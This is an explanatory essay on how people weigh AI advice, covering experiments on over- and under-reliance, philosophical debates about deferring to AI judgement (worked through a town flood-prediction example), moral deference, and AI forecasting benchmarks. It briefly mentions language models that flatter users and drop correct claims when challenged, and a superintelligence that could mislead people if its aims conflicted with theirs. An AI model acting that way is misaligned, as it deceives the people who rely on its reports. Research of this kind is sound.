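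These figures could mean that people can't tell good advice from bad, or that they are reluctant to take any advice. Berger and colleagues separate these two explanations with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. Here the "signal" is that the AI is right. Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, the hit rate H is the share of correct advice that the person follows, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice they follow.

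The function z turns each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination (d′) is zero for someone who follows good and bad advice equally often, and rises as the two rates move apart. Bias (c) is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it. People followed good advice 34% of the time (the hit rate) and bad advice 20% of the time (the false alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. By this measure, they discriminated poorly between good and bad advice and rejected too much advice overall.

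If h is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's, if their errors are independent, and if people never change an answer that the AI shares, accuracy with advice is

ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and where the person is wrong and follows correct advice. If an engineer is right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, the sum is 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 75%. That is 5 points better than the engineer alone, 5 points worse than the AI alone and 7 points worse than the tree.

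The table shows how the engineer's accuracy would change with a different bias or better discrimination. The best bias is the one that gives the highest accuracy for a given level of discrimination.

| Engineer's use of advice | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed (d′ = 0.43, c = 0.63) | 34% | 20% | 75.4% |
| Same discrimination, no bias | 59% | 41% | 78.2% |
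| Same discrimination, best bias | 93% | 85% | 80.4% |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 1), no bias | 69% | 31% | 82.3% |
| Better discrimination (d′ = 1), best bias | 85% | 52% | 83.2% |

Most of the observed loss comes from engineers' reluctance to accept advice, since an engineer just as poor at telling good advice from bad could gain 5 points by accepting advice more often. But that engineer would approve nearly everything and end up only 0.4 points above the AI alone. Human judgement can add much only if engineers get better at telling good advice from bad.

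Which fault reduces accuracy more depends on the task. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so taking more advice would have been enough to match the tree. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination would have helped. The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

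Explanations did not reliably improve discrimination. Four of the ten datasets included a total of 16 conditions with some form of explanation, covering another 50,390 decisions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. For dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one.

All three conditions in which advice did better came from the hotel reviews, where people were close to guessing and so were poor tie-breakers. Advice had its largest lead, 6 points, when participants saw the AI's verdict and were told how accurate the AI was, which helps people who can't judge the individual case.

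### People who give up their own answer

Experiments with language models have found the opposite fault. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked each participant six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that their AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

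In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. Across the experiments that scored correctness, participants with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Yet where the researchers measured confidence, people with AI were more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without it.

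Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. It can be reasonable to rely on a source that is usually right, even when it turns out to be mistaken. Participants had no way of knowing that the system was unreliable on these questions, and several newer models often answer most of them correctly. The experiments do show that a ready answer can remove the doubt that might have kept someone from answering. Some participants must also have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, since the group with AI answered more questions and got fewer correct.

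A person who uses an assistant repeatedly might learn to distrust it if it keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Participants first answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, one group's assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, while another group's argued for the wrong one. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of.

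Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation became more discerning about which assistant to trust. The previously helpful assistant talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance, so hearing four wrong arguments in a row had not made people any harder to mislead.

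In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong somewhat more often than the helpful one, but the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random in the third experiment, so their result is stronger evidence than the correlation in the reanalysis of the 2024 studies. However, the assistants were always right or always wrong, which gave participants an unusually clear record to learn from.

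### Visible reasoning

Many language models also display some of their reasoning. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this invites people to defer to the model rather than helping them find its mistakes. Text presented as steps of thought makes a system look like a mind that understands the problem, even if the steps don't match the computation that produced the answer. People may then defer to the system if they also believe it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues want to discourage asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't include an experiment.

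Some evidence suggests that readers judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with planted errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who missed an error continued to trust the model.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates AI answers, half of them wrong, to university-entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most of the graduates to solve themselves. Participants saw the answer alone, or with the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

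| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that showing people the AI's full reasoning persuades them without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong. Their figures only partly support this. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by about 2, and it led to as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. The main difference was that two-sided arguments made people more willing to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few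 points could easily be due to chance. Nobody scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why people reject advice in one setting and accept it in another

The form of the advice explains part of the contrast. Most of the AI systems in Berger and colleagues' datasets gave a label or a probability, whereas the assistants in Jones and colleagues' experiments gave arguments for their answers. In the third of those experiments, some participants saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer. The rates below come from that experiment's first four questions, for people who disagreed with the assistant and received no feedback. The discrimination and bias scores use the same formulas as before.

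| Form of advice | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |

Participants were about as reluctant to accept hints as people were to accept advice in the ten datasets. In conversation, participants from the same pool were ready to accept the assistant's advice on the same set of questions. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong, perhaps because people who knew something about a question could notice when an argument for the wrong answer didn't hold together. In the first two experiments, where participants had little confidence about the final question, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

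Accepting advice readily can improve accuracy. If the engineer followed advice at the rates seen in conversation, accuracy with an 80% accurate AI would be 82.7%, better than either alone. With an AI that is right only half the time, it would be 65.4%, below the engineer's unaided 70%. At the lower rates from the ten datasets, the engineer's accuracy would be 75.4% with the better AI and 68.1% with the worse one. Fluent advice therefore helps more when the AI is accurate and does more harm when it isn't, so people who rely on it need to know how accurate it is.

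People may begin with a high opinion of an AI adviser. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, a language model persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. The researchers told participants only that they were talking to "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI, and its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. By the final conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the track record made little difference (51% and 45%).

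In all four experiments, participants who were surer of their answers were harder to persuade. Berger and colleagues' rates count only cases where a person had an answer and the AI opposed it, whereas people had no answer to many of the film questions. Someone can refuse to change a diagnosis they have made and still accept whatever an AI says about the colour of a uniform.

People were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a correct answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. Participants who had to request advice then did so less often, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. Accuracy among people with AI rose from 7–11% to 14–17%. But they still declined to answer at most 8% of questions, compared with up to 41% for people without AI. Larger stakes might have a larger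 effect, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

### Remedies at the moment of decision

Most remedies try to reduce overreliance by making people more cautious about accepting AI advice. This helps people who accept too much of it but harms people who already reject most good advice. A remedy that made people better at telling good advice from bad would help both groups.

One common remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which also includes withholding information. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have in one-off decisions. But three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, especially among people less inclined to effortful thinking.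 *Who Does What?* (2026) also describes mixed results, including cases where forcing made overreliance worse.

People who answer before they see the AI's advice may keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. In five of the eight studies that supplied Berger and colleagues' datasets, people judged each case without AI before they judged it with the AI's advice, and they took up little of the correct advice. But answering first also leaves a record of what people would have decided alone, which an organisation can use to find out whether they accept too much advice or too little. The organisation can also send cases where the person and the AI disagree to a second person who hasn't seen the advice.

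Another approach is to slow people down by delaying the advice or making them request it. In the film experiments, making people request it seemed to have little effect. They declined 2% of questions without stakes and 8% with stakes when they had to ask for the AI's answer, compared with 1% and 7% in a separate experiment where the answer appeared automatically. A forced pause gives people time to think but no new information, so it probably helps only those who already know enough to find the mistake.

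Showing people evidence in place of a verdict could improve discrimination itself, provided they can check the evidence. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. The engineer could quickly check a gauge reading from the last storm, but not the output of a complex flood model. Even checkable evidence may help only for a while. In the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, the benefit of showing evidence faded as the unaided raters improved.

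Splitting an AI system's advice into smaller conclusions does not show people the evidence for it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Seeing the two conclusions made people follow the advice more when the conclusions agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but made no difference when they conflicted.

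The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its conclusion matched the participant's. Agreement was therefore no indication that the AI was right, and participants were mistaken to treat it as proof. Outside the experiment, agreement often does signal accuracy, so relying on it might serve people better. But agreement is a poor guide when both conclusions rest on the same mistake.

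The best-supported remedy is to show people how the advice turned out. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback on four short conversations was enough to make people much warier of an assistant that had been wrong each time. Berger, Burton and colleagues also found, in three studies with detailed enough data, that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. The engineer could practise on past storms, using the AI's advice to predict which streets flooded and then checking which did. The town could also measure the engineer's hit and false alarm rates from this exercise if it recorded an unaided prediction first. This works for predictions about streets because there have been many storms, but the town will decide only once whether to build the barrier, and it may wait decades to learn whether the advice was good.

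## How much weight a person should give to an AI's judgement

Suppose a town's AI system is right 95% of the time about whether a street will flood, and the town's engineer is right 70% of the time. The AI predicts that Mill Lane will stay dry tonight, but the engineer expects a flood. Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position should do. Some think the AI's verdict should replace the engineer's own reasons, while others think the engineer should weigh the verdict alongside those reasons.

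### The case for full deference

According to preemptionism, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) illustrates it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. The driver still knows about being in a hurry and the risk of a fine, but does not weigh them when deciding. Similarly, an engineer who treated an AI as an authority would remember their own reasons for expecting a flood but would not weigh them against the AI's prediction.

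The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records. Applied to the engineer, it has three premises:

1. The AI is right more often than the engineer about questions of this kind.
2. The engineer has no other information that would show which of the AI's answers are wrong.
3. The engineer wants to be right as often as possible.

Raz asks what happens if someone in this position gives the authority's answer extra weight but sometimes keeps their own. If the engineer and the AI make mistakes independently, they disagree about 32% of streets, and the AI is right in 89% of those disagreements. An engineer who kept their own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen without any further information, would be right about 89% of streets, compared with 95% if they always followed the AI. Any such compromise lowers accuracy, so the engineer does best by always following the AI.

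Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the other 25%. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The case for deferring to an AI's judgement is broadest for a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people across most fields. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the principle that humanity should defer to such a system whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours. But we would have access only to what the system told us, and a system with accurate beliefs might still mislead us if its aims conflicted with ours. The argument therefore also assumes that the system reports its beliefs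 honestly.

Lackey argues that the track record argument doesn't establish preemptionism, even if a person should always follow the authority. An engineer who treated the AI's answer as evidence that outweighed everything else would give the same answers as one who accepted it without weighing any evidence, and would be right just as often.

The two engineers would differ if the AI said something absurd. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. But the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by comparing it with what else they know about pills, and Lackey says this is just weighing evidence. People also need evidence to choose an authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing what they say because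 they are authorities.

Lackey adds that some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it except when one knows it is wrong. This is true, but Raz assumed that there was "no other relevant information available", so his argument applies only to people who have no such information.

### AI output as one reason among others

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this dispute to AI systems that have proved more reliable than people in some field. AI preemptionism is the view that users should replace their own reasons with such a system's output. Lange thinks this is even more appealing than deference to human experts, because an AI system in a narrow field doesn't get tired, gives more reproducible answers and can improve faster than a person. Lange also suggests that AI systems are free of social and economic pressures. But their makers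 do face these pressures. For example, a company that supplies a flood model might also sell flood barriers.

Lange nevertheless rejects AI preemptionism, arguing that AI makes three familiar objections to it more serious. One concerns uncritical deference. Even a good expert can overlook something that a layperson knows, but AI systems have such impressive records that users may assume the system has already considered their reasons.

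Another objection is that deference can entrench bad beliefs. Lackey's example is somebody raised among white supremacists, who may sincerely judge the group's teachings to be the best guide because the group also taught them how to judge. Lange argues that AI systems can have a similar effect by selecting what people read, and that they don't hesitate or show their reasoning in ways that would help people spot a poor adviser. The second point fits a flood model that outputs a single number better than it fits current language models. Language models can express doubt and display reasoning, although neither reliably shows whether they are right.

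Deference can also leave people without grounds for what they believe. A doctor who replaces their own assessment with an opaque system's diagnosis doesn't know what supports it. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that this can undermine doctors' knowledge even when the system is very accurate. Lackey points out that if an authority turns out to be a bad one, somebody who has relied on it for years will have little to fall back on, because they had no reason to gather other evidence.

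Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, in which the user combines the AI's output with their other reasons. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders that deference if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if the user has reasons the AI plausibly didn't consider. Lange accepts that few current systems would easily qualify for this default trust, but thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

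This rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The engineer's ordinary opinion about Mill Lane fits none of the four situations, since the engineer is much less reliable than the AI and has no new evidence. Under the rule, the engineer would therefore just defer to the AI and put the chance of a flood at 5%.

Weighing all the evidence would give a different figure. Suppose that, of the streets the AI predicts will stay dry, 5% flood anyway, and that the engineer predicts a flood for 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The chance of a flood is then 0.05 × 0.7 / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 11%. Mill Lane will still probably stay dry, but the difference could affect what the town does. If sandbags cost £1,000 and would prevent £12,000 of damage in a flood, they aren't worth buying at a 5% risk, when the expected saving is £600, but they are at 11%, when it is about £1,300.

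### A fact that the AI lacks

Now suppose that the engineer walks down Mill Lane before the storm and finds that its drainage pump has failed. The AI has no data on pumps. The town's records contain 1,000 earlier cases in which the AI predicted that a street would stay dry, and it was wrong in 50 of them. The street's pump had failed in 40 of those 50 cases, but in only 19 of the 950 where the AI was right. The street therefore flooded in 40 of the 59 cases with a failed pump, so the chance of a flood in Mill Lane is about 68%.

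The engineer should therefore overrule the AI, despite being much less accurate in general. The AI's 95% is an average over all its predictions that a street will stay dry, and Mill Lane, because its pump has failed, belongs to a small group of streets for which those predictions are usually wrong.

A weaker fact would not be enough to outweigh the AI's judgement. Suppose the engineer had found leaves over the drains, and the records showed leaves in 30 of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong and 190 of the 950 where it was right. Of the 220 streets with leaves, 30 flooded, or about 14%. The leaves make a flood more likely than the AI's record alone would suggest, but the AI is still probably right.

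The general calculation uses odds. When the AI predicts that a street will stay dry,

odds of a flood = (5/95) × (how often the fact occurs when the street floods / how often it occurs when the street stays dry)

When an AI is right 95% of the time, a fact should overturn its prediction if the fact is more than 19 times as common in cases where the AI was wrong as in cases where it was right. The failed pump, with a ratio of 40, should overturn the prediction, but the leaves, with a ratio of 3, should not. The threshold would be 4 for an AI that was right 80% of the time and 99 for one that was right 99% of the time. What a person knows should therefore change the answer less often when the AI is better.

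Neither philosophical view provides this threshold. Raz's argument doesn't apply, because the engineer has relevant information. Under Lange's rule, the pump and the leaves are both grounds for reconsidering, since the AI plausibly considered neither. But the rule doesn't specify how strong such evidence has to be.

The engineer will rarely have such tidy records. More often they will have only a sense that the pump matters a lot, based on the same judgement that is wrong about 30% of streets. They may also be mistaken about what the AI has taken into account. Even without data on pumps, the AI may have learned that Mill Lane floods after power cuts, which stop the pump. If so, its prediction may already include some of the risk, and the engineer would count that part twice by adjusting for the pump.

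Overruling the AI too readily can do more harm than always following it. Suppose that in 1,000 predictions the engineer overrules the AI 100 times and catches 30 of its 50 mistakes. The other 70 times, the engineer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and accuracy falls from 95% to 91%. To improve on the AI's accuracy, the engineer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected 80% of wrong advice and 66% of right advice, a ratio of only 1.2. An engineer with similar skill shouldn't overrule this AI on a general impression, but could reasonably do so because of a few kinds of fact that the town had agreed on in advance, such as a failed pump or a jammed sluice gate.

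The engineer could also tell the AI about the pump and ask for a new prediction, as Lange suggests. This works only if the AI gives the fact the right weight. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged each of 14 language models 2,310 times with scripted objections to its answers, such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of responses, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

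These objections contained no new facts, so the study doesn't measure how models would respond to news of a failed pump. It does show that some models often change their answers when challenged without new evidence, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the pump was the reason. Polite agreement is even weaker evidence, because the models apologised in a third of their responses and kept the same claim in 59% of those. The engineer can reduce this problem by starting a new conversation and listing the failed pump among the other data, without revealing which answer they expect.

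### Whether an AI can be an authority

These calculations base authority on reliability, but philosophers usually require more. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than other people and shares that knowledge through testimony, which usually requires an intention to communicate. AI systems probably have no beliefs or intentions, in which case they would not count as authorities. But people relate to them in many of the ways novices relate to experts, so Rico Hauswald proposes changing the definition. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) quotes his revised account, on which deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of truth to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest.

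Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Bell would keep the usual concepts and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, unless some difference between the two affects the question. To choose between two flood models, for example, the town could compare their track records, possible biases and agreement with other sources, as it would with two hydrologists. This approach seems more useful to the town than a new definition, because it suggests what to check.

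Mizrahi argues that language models don't deserve this status if they are "bullshit machines", or if nobody can hold them accountable for their outputs. In the title of a January 2026 reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". A flood model also has no concern for the truth, but its forecasts could still be right 95% of the time. Whether a system's outputs are good evidence depends on its measured accuracy.

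Some writers argue that people may trust an opaque AI system as they trust experts, whose reasoning laypeople usually can't follow either. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Boisseau (2026) rejects the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) proposes that an AI system can't be an expert by itself, but a person and an AI system together can be.

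Boisseau's caution about blind trust seems right, whatever one calls the AI. When a layperson can't judge a hydrologist's reasoning, other hydrologists usually can, but there may be nobody who can follow a neural network's. Testing the network's predictions against real floods can make up for this, as long as the testers are competent and honest.

Accountability is a separate problem. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the common view that science needs trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held to account. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if people accept responsibility for them. That seems too strong for Mill Lane, since a 95% record is the same evidence whoever is responsible for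 it. But responsibility may affect whether the record lasts, because a supplier that has to pay for mistakes has more reason to retest its model after an update.

### Moral deference

Suppose the council then asks the AI whether it is morally acceptable to leave Mill Lane to the sea to protect the town centre, and the AI says yes. Councillors who would trust its estimate of a flood's depth may hesitate to accept this answer. Moral deference means adopting a moral judgement because somebody else holds it, and many philosophers find it troubling even when the source is reliable.

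It is hard to decide how much weight to give an AI's judgement, partly because it is hard to find out whether that judgement is reliable. Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's argument that the easiest way to identify experts is to check independently who gets things right, and that no such check exists for moral expertise.

Moral deference would seem odd even if the council knew the AI was reliable. A councillor who voted to give up the street because the AI approved might do the right thing without seeing why it was right. They couldn't explain the decision to the residents, or tell whether it would still be right if there were a care home on the street. We also tend to admire people for responding to other people's needs, and following a reliable source without seeing the need is less admirable.

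Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist hasn't seen the test results and is relying only on the word of a competent colleague. She may well know the diagnosis, but she can't answer the patient's questions about it, and Lackey argues that experts who make such assertions must be able to answer them. Councillors who tell residents that it is fair to abandon their homes should surely be able to answer the residents' questions too.

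Some philosophers defend moral deference in particular cases. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, argues that it can help people who suspect their own judgement is biased, because further reflection may only lead them to rationalise the advice away. A councillor who owns a shop in the town centre has good reason to distrust their own judgement about Mill Lane. But this defence only holds if the adviser doesn't share or encourage the bias, and language models tend to flatter their users, as Bell also mentions.

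Another reply is that people can understand the advice they follow. Lackey thinks that experts should always act as advisers, whose testimony people weigh with their other evidence. Her example is a hospital ethics consultant who explains the issues, listens to the family's values and answers questions. An AI could likewise remind the council of an old promise to protect Mill Lane, or explain why compensation might make a difference. Councillors who saw why these points mattered would have their own reasons for the decision and wouldn't need to rely on the AI's word.

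This answers much of the worry about moral deference, but it also limits how much the AI can contribute. If the AI were right for reasons the councillors couldn't follow, they would have to either defer without understanding or reject an answer that was probably correct.

People can also think they understand when they don't. Lackey suggests that even if we can't tell which adviser is more reliable, we can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and is open-minded. These qualities may be some evidence of good judgement in people, but they are weaker evidence in language models, because developers train models to be clear and patient, and a model can be both while giving bad advice. Councillors could learn more by asking for the best case against the AI's answer, checking its factual claims and testing its principle on cases where they are already sure what is right.

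### When everyone defers

A group can lose its members' independent judgements if they all defer to an AI, even when each has good reason to. Suppose the town has four engineers, each right 70% of the time and independent of the AI and one another. An engineer with only their own opinion to weigh against the AI's should follow the AI. But if all four do so before they report to the council, the council will hear the AI's prediction five times and may mistake it for agreement among five independent judges.

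If the engineers had worked separately and all four had predicted a flood in Mill Lane, the council should have believed them over the AI. Each prediction multiplies the odds of a flood by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the four together multiply them by about 30. This raises the odds from 1:19 to about 1.6:1, or a 61% chance. With only three engineers, all predicting a flood, the chance would have been 40%.

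The direct gain in accuracy is small. If the council overruled the AI whenever all four engineers disagreed with it, it would correct a mistake in 1.2% of cases and introduce one in 0.8%. The engineers' separate predictions are probably more valuable as a check on the AI. If an update reduced the AI's accuracy from 95% to 80%, it would disagree with each engineer 38% of the time instead of 32%. With predictions for enough streets, the town could notice the increase before the next storm.

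Engineers have little personal reason to provide this check. Working out an independent prediction might take an afternoon, the engineer should usually adopt the AI's answer anyway, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Lange expects the total evidence view to keep people engaged because they have to look for reasons not to defer, but this may not motivate them enough if they almost never find one. The town could instead require engineers to record their own predictions before seeing the AI's, and still let them act on the AI's.

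*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* similarly warns that relying on AI or expert consensus to combat misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, and may harm the public debate in which people challenge one another's claims. The town would need that debate even more for the decision to abandon Mill Lane than it does for flood predictions, because no later flood could show that the AI's moral judgement was wrong. The main chance of finding a mistake would come from residents who had thought the question through for themselves.

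## Forecasting: whether people still improve on AI predictions

Forecasting is the cleanest test of whether people still add anything to AI judgement. If the town engineer and the AI each give a probability that the harbour will flood before March, the town can score both forecasts in March, and neither can look up the outcome in advance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests on past events can overstate an AI's skill, because the AI may have seen the outcome in its training data or its sources may include information from after the forecast date.

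The usual scores also reward honesty. Someone who believes a flood has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Forecasting also has a high human standard, set by "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

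### How AI caught up

Researchers initially studied whether machines could help human forecasters. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined people's forecasts of geopolitical events with those of statistical models, and Tiwari and colleagues list it among the hybrid systems that outperformed their individual sources. In a 2024 experiment, people who could consult a language-model assistant forecast about 23% more accurately than a control group. That figure doesn't show that the assisted forecasters were better than an AI working alone, because it compares them with other people. At the time, though, good human forecasters were still clearly better than AI.

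The forecasting website Metaculus has measured professional forecasters' lead over AI since 2024 in a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 questions on subjects such as elections, petrol prices and company announcements. They had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. AI bots answered the same questions without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus selected the ten best bots using 198 other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot into the team. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

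For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

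| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap of 0.26 points could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A large difference between the teams is therefore unlikely, though this doesn't prove that they were equally good. In spring, the 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which corresponds to about 67% to 72% in the last column. Individual professionals have kept more of their lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

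AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and bots. In the cup that ended in September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won, told reporters that building it had taken less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars.

The cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval. As the Hindustan Times notes, its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the cup gives the most points to those who stay closest to the truth for longest. This scoring favours bots, which can keep forecasting every question. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports, for example, that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd among 1,130 entrants in the spring cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had answered fewer.

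### The dispute over parity

The broadest claim that AI systems forecast as well as people comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It includes "dataset questions", generated from sources such as economic statistics, and "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

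Cassi's system did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were lower, between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real gap is more plausible for them. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

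Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, gives this problem more weight in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

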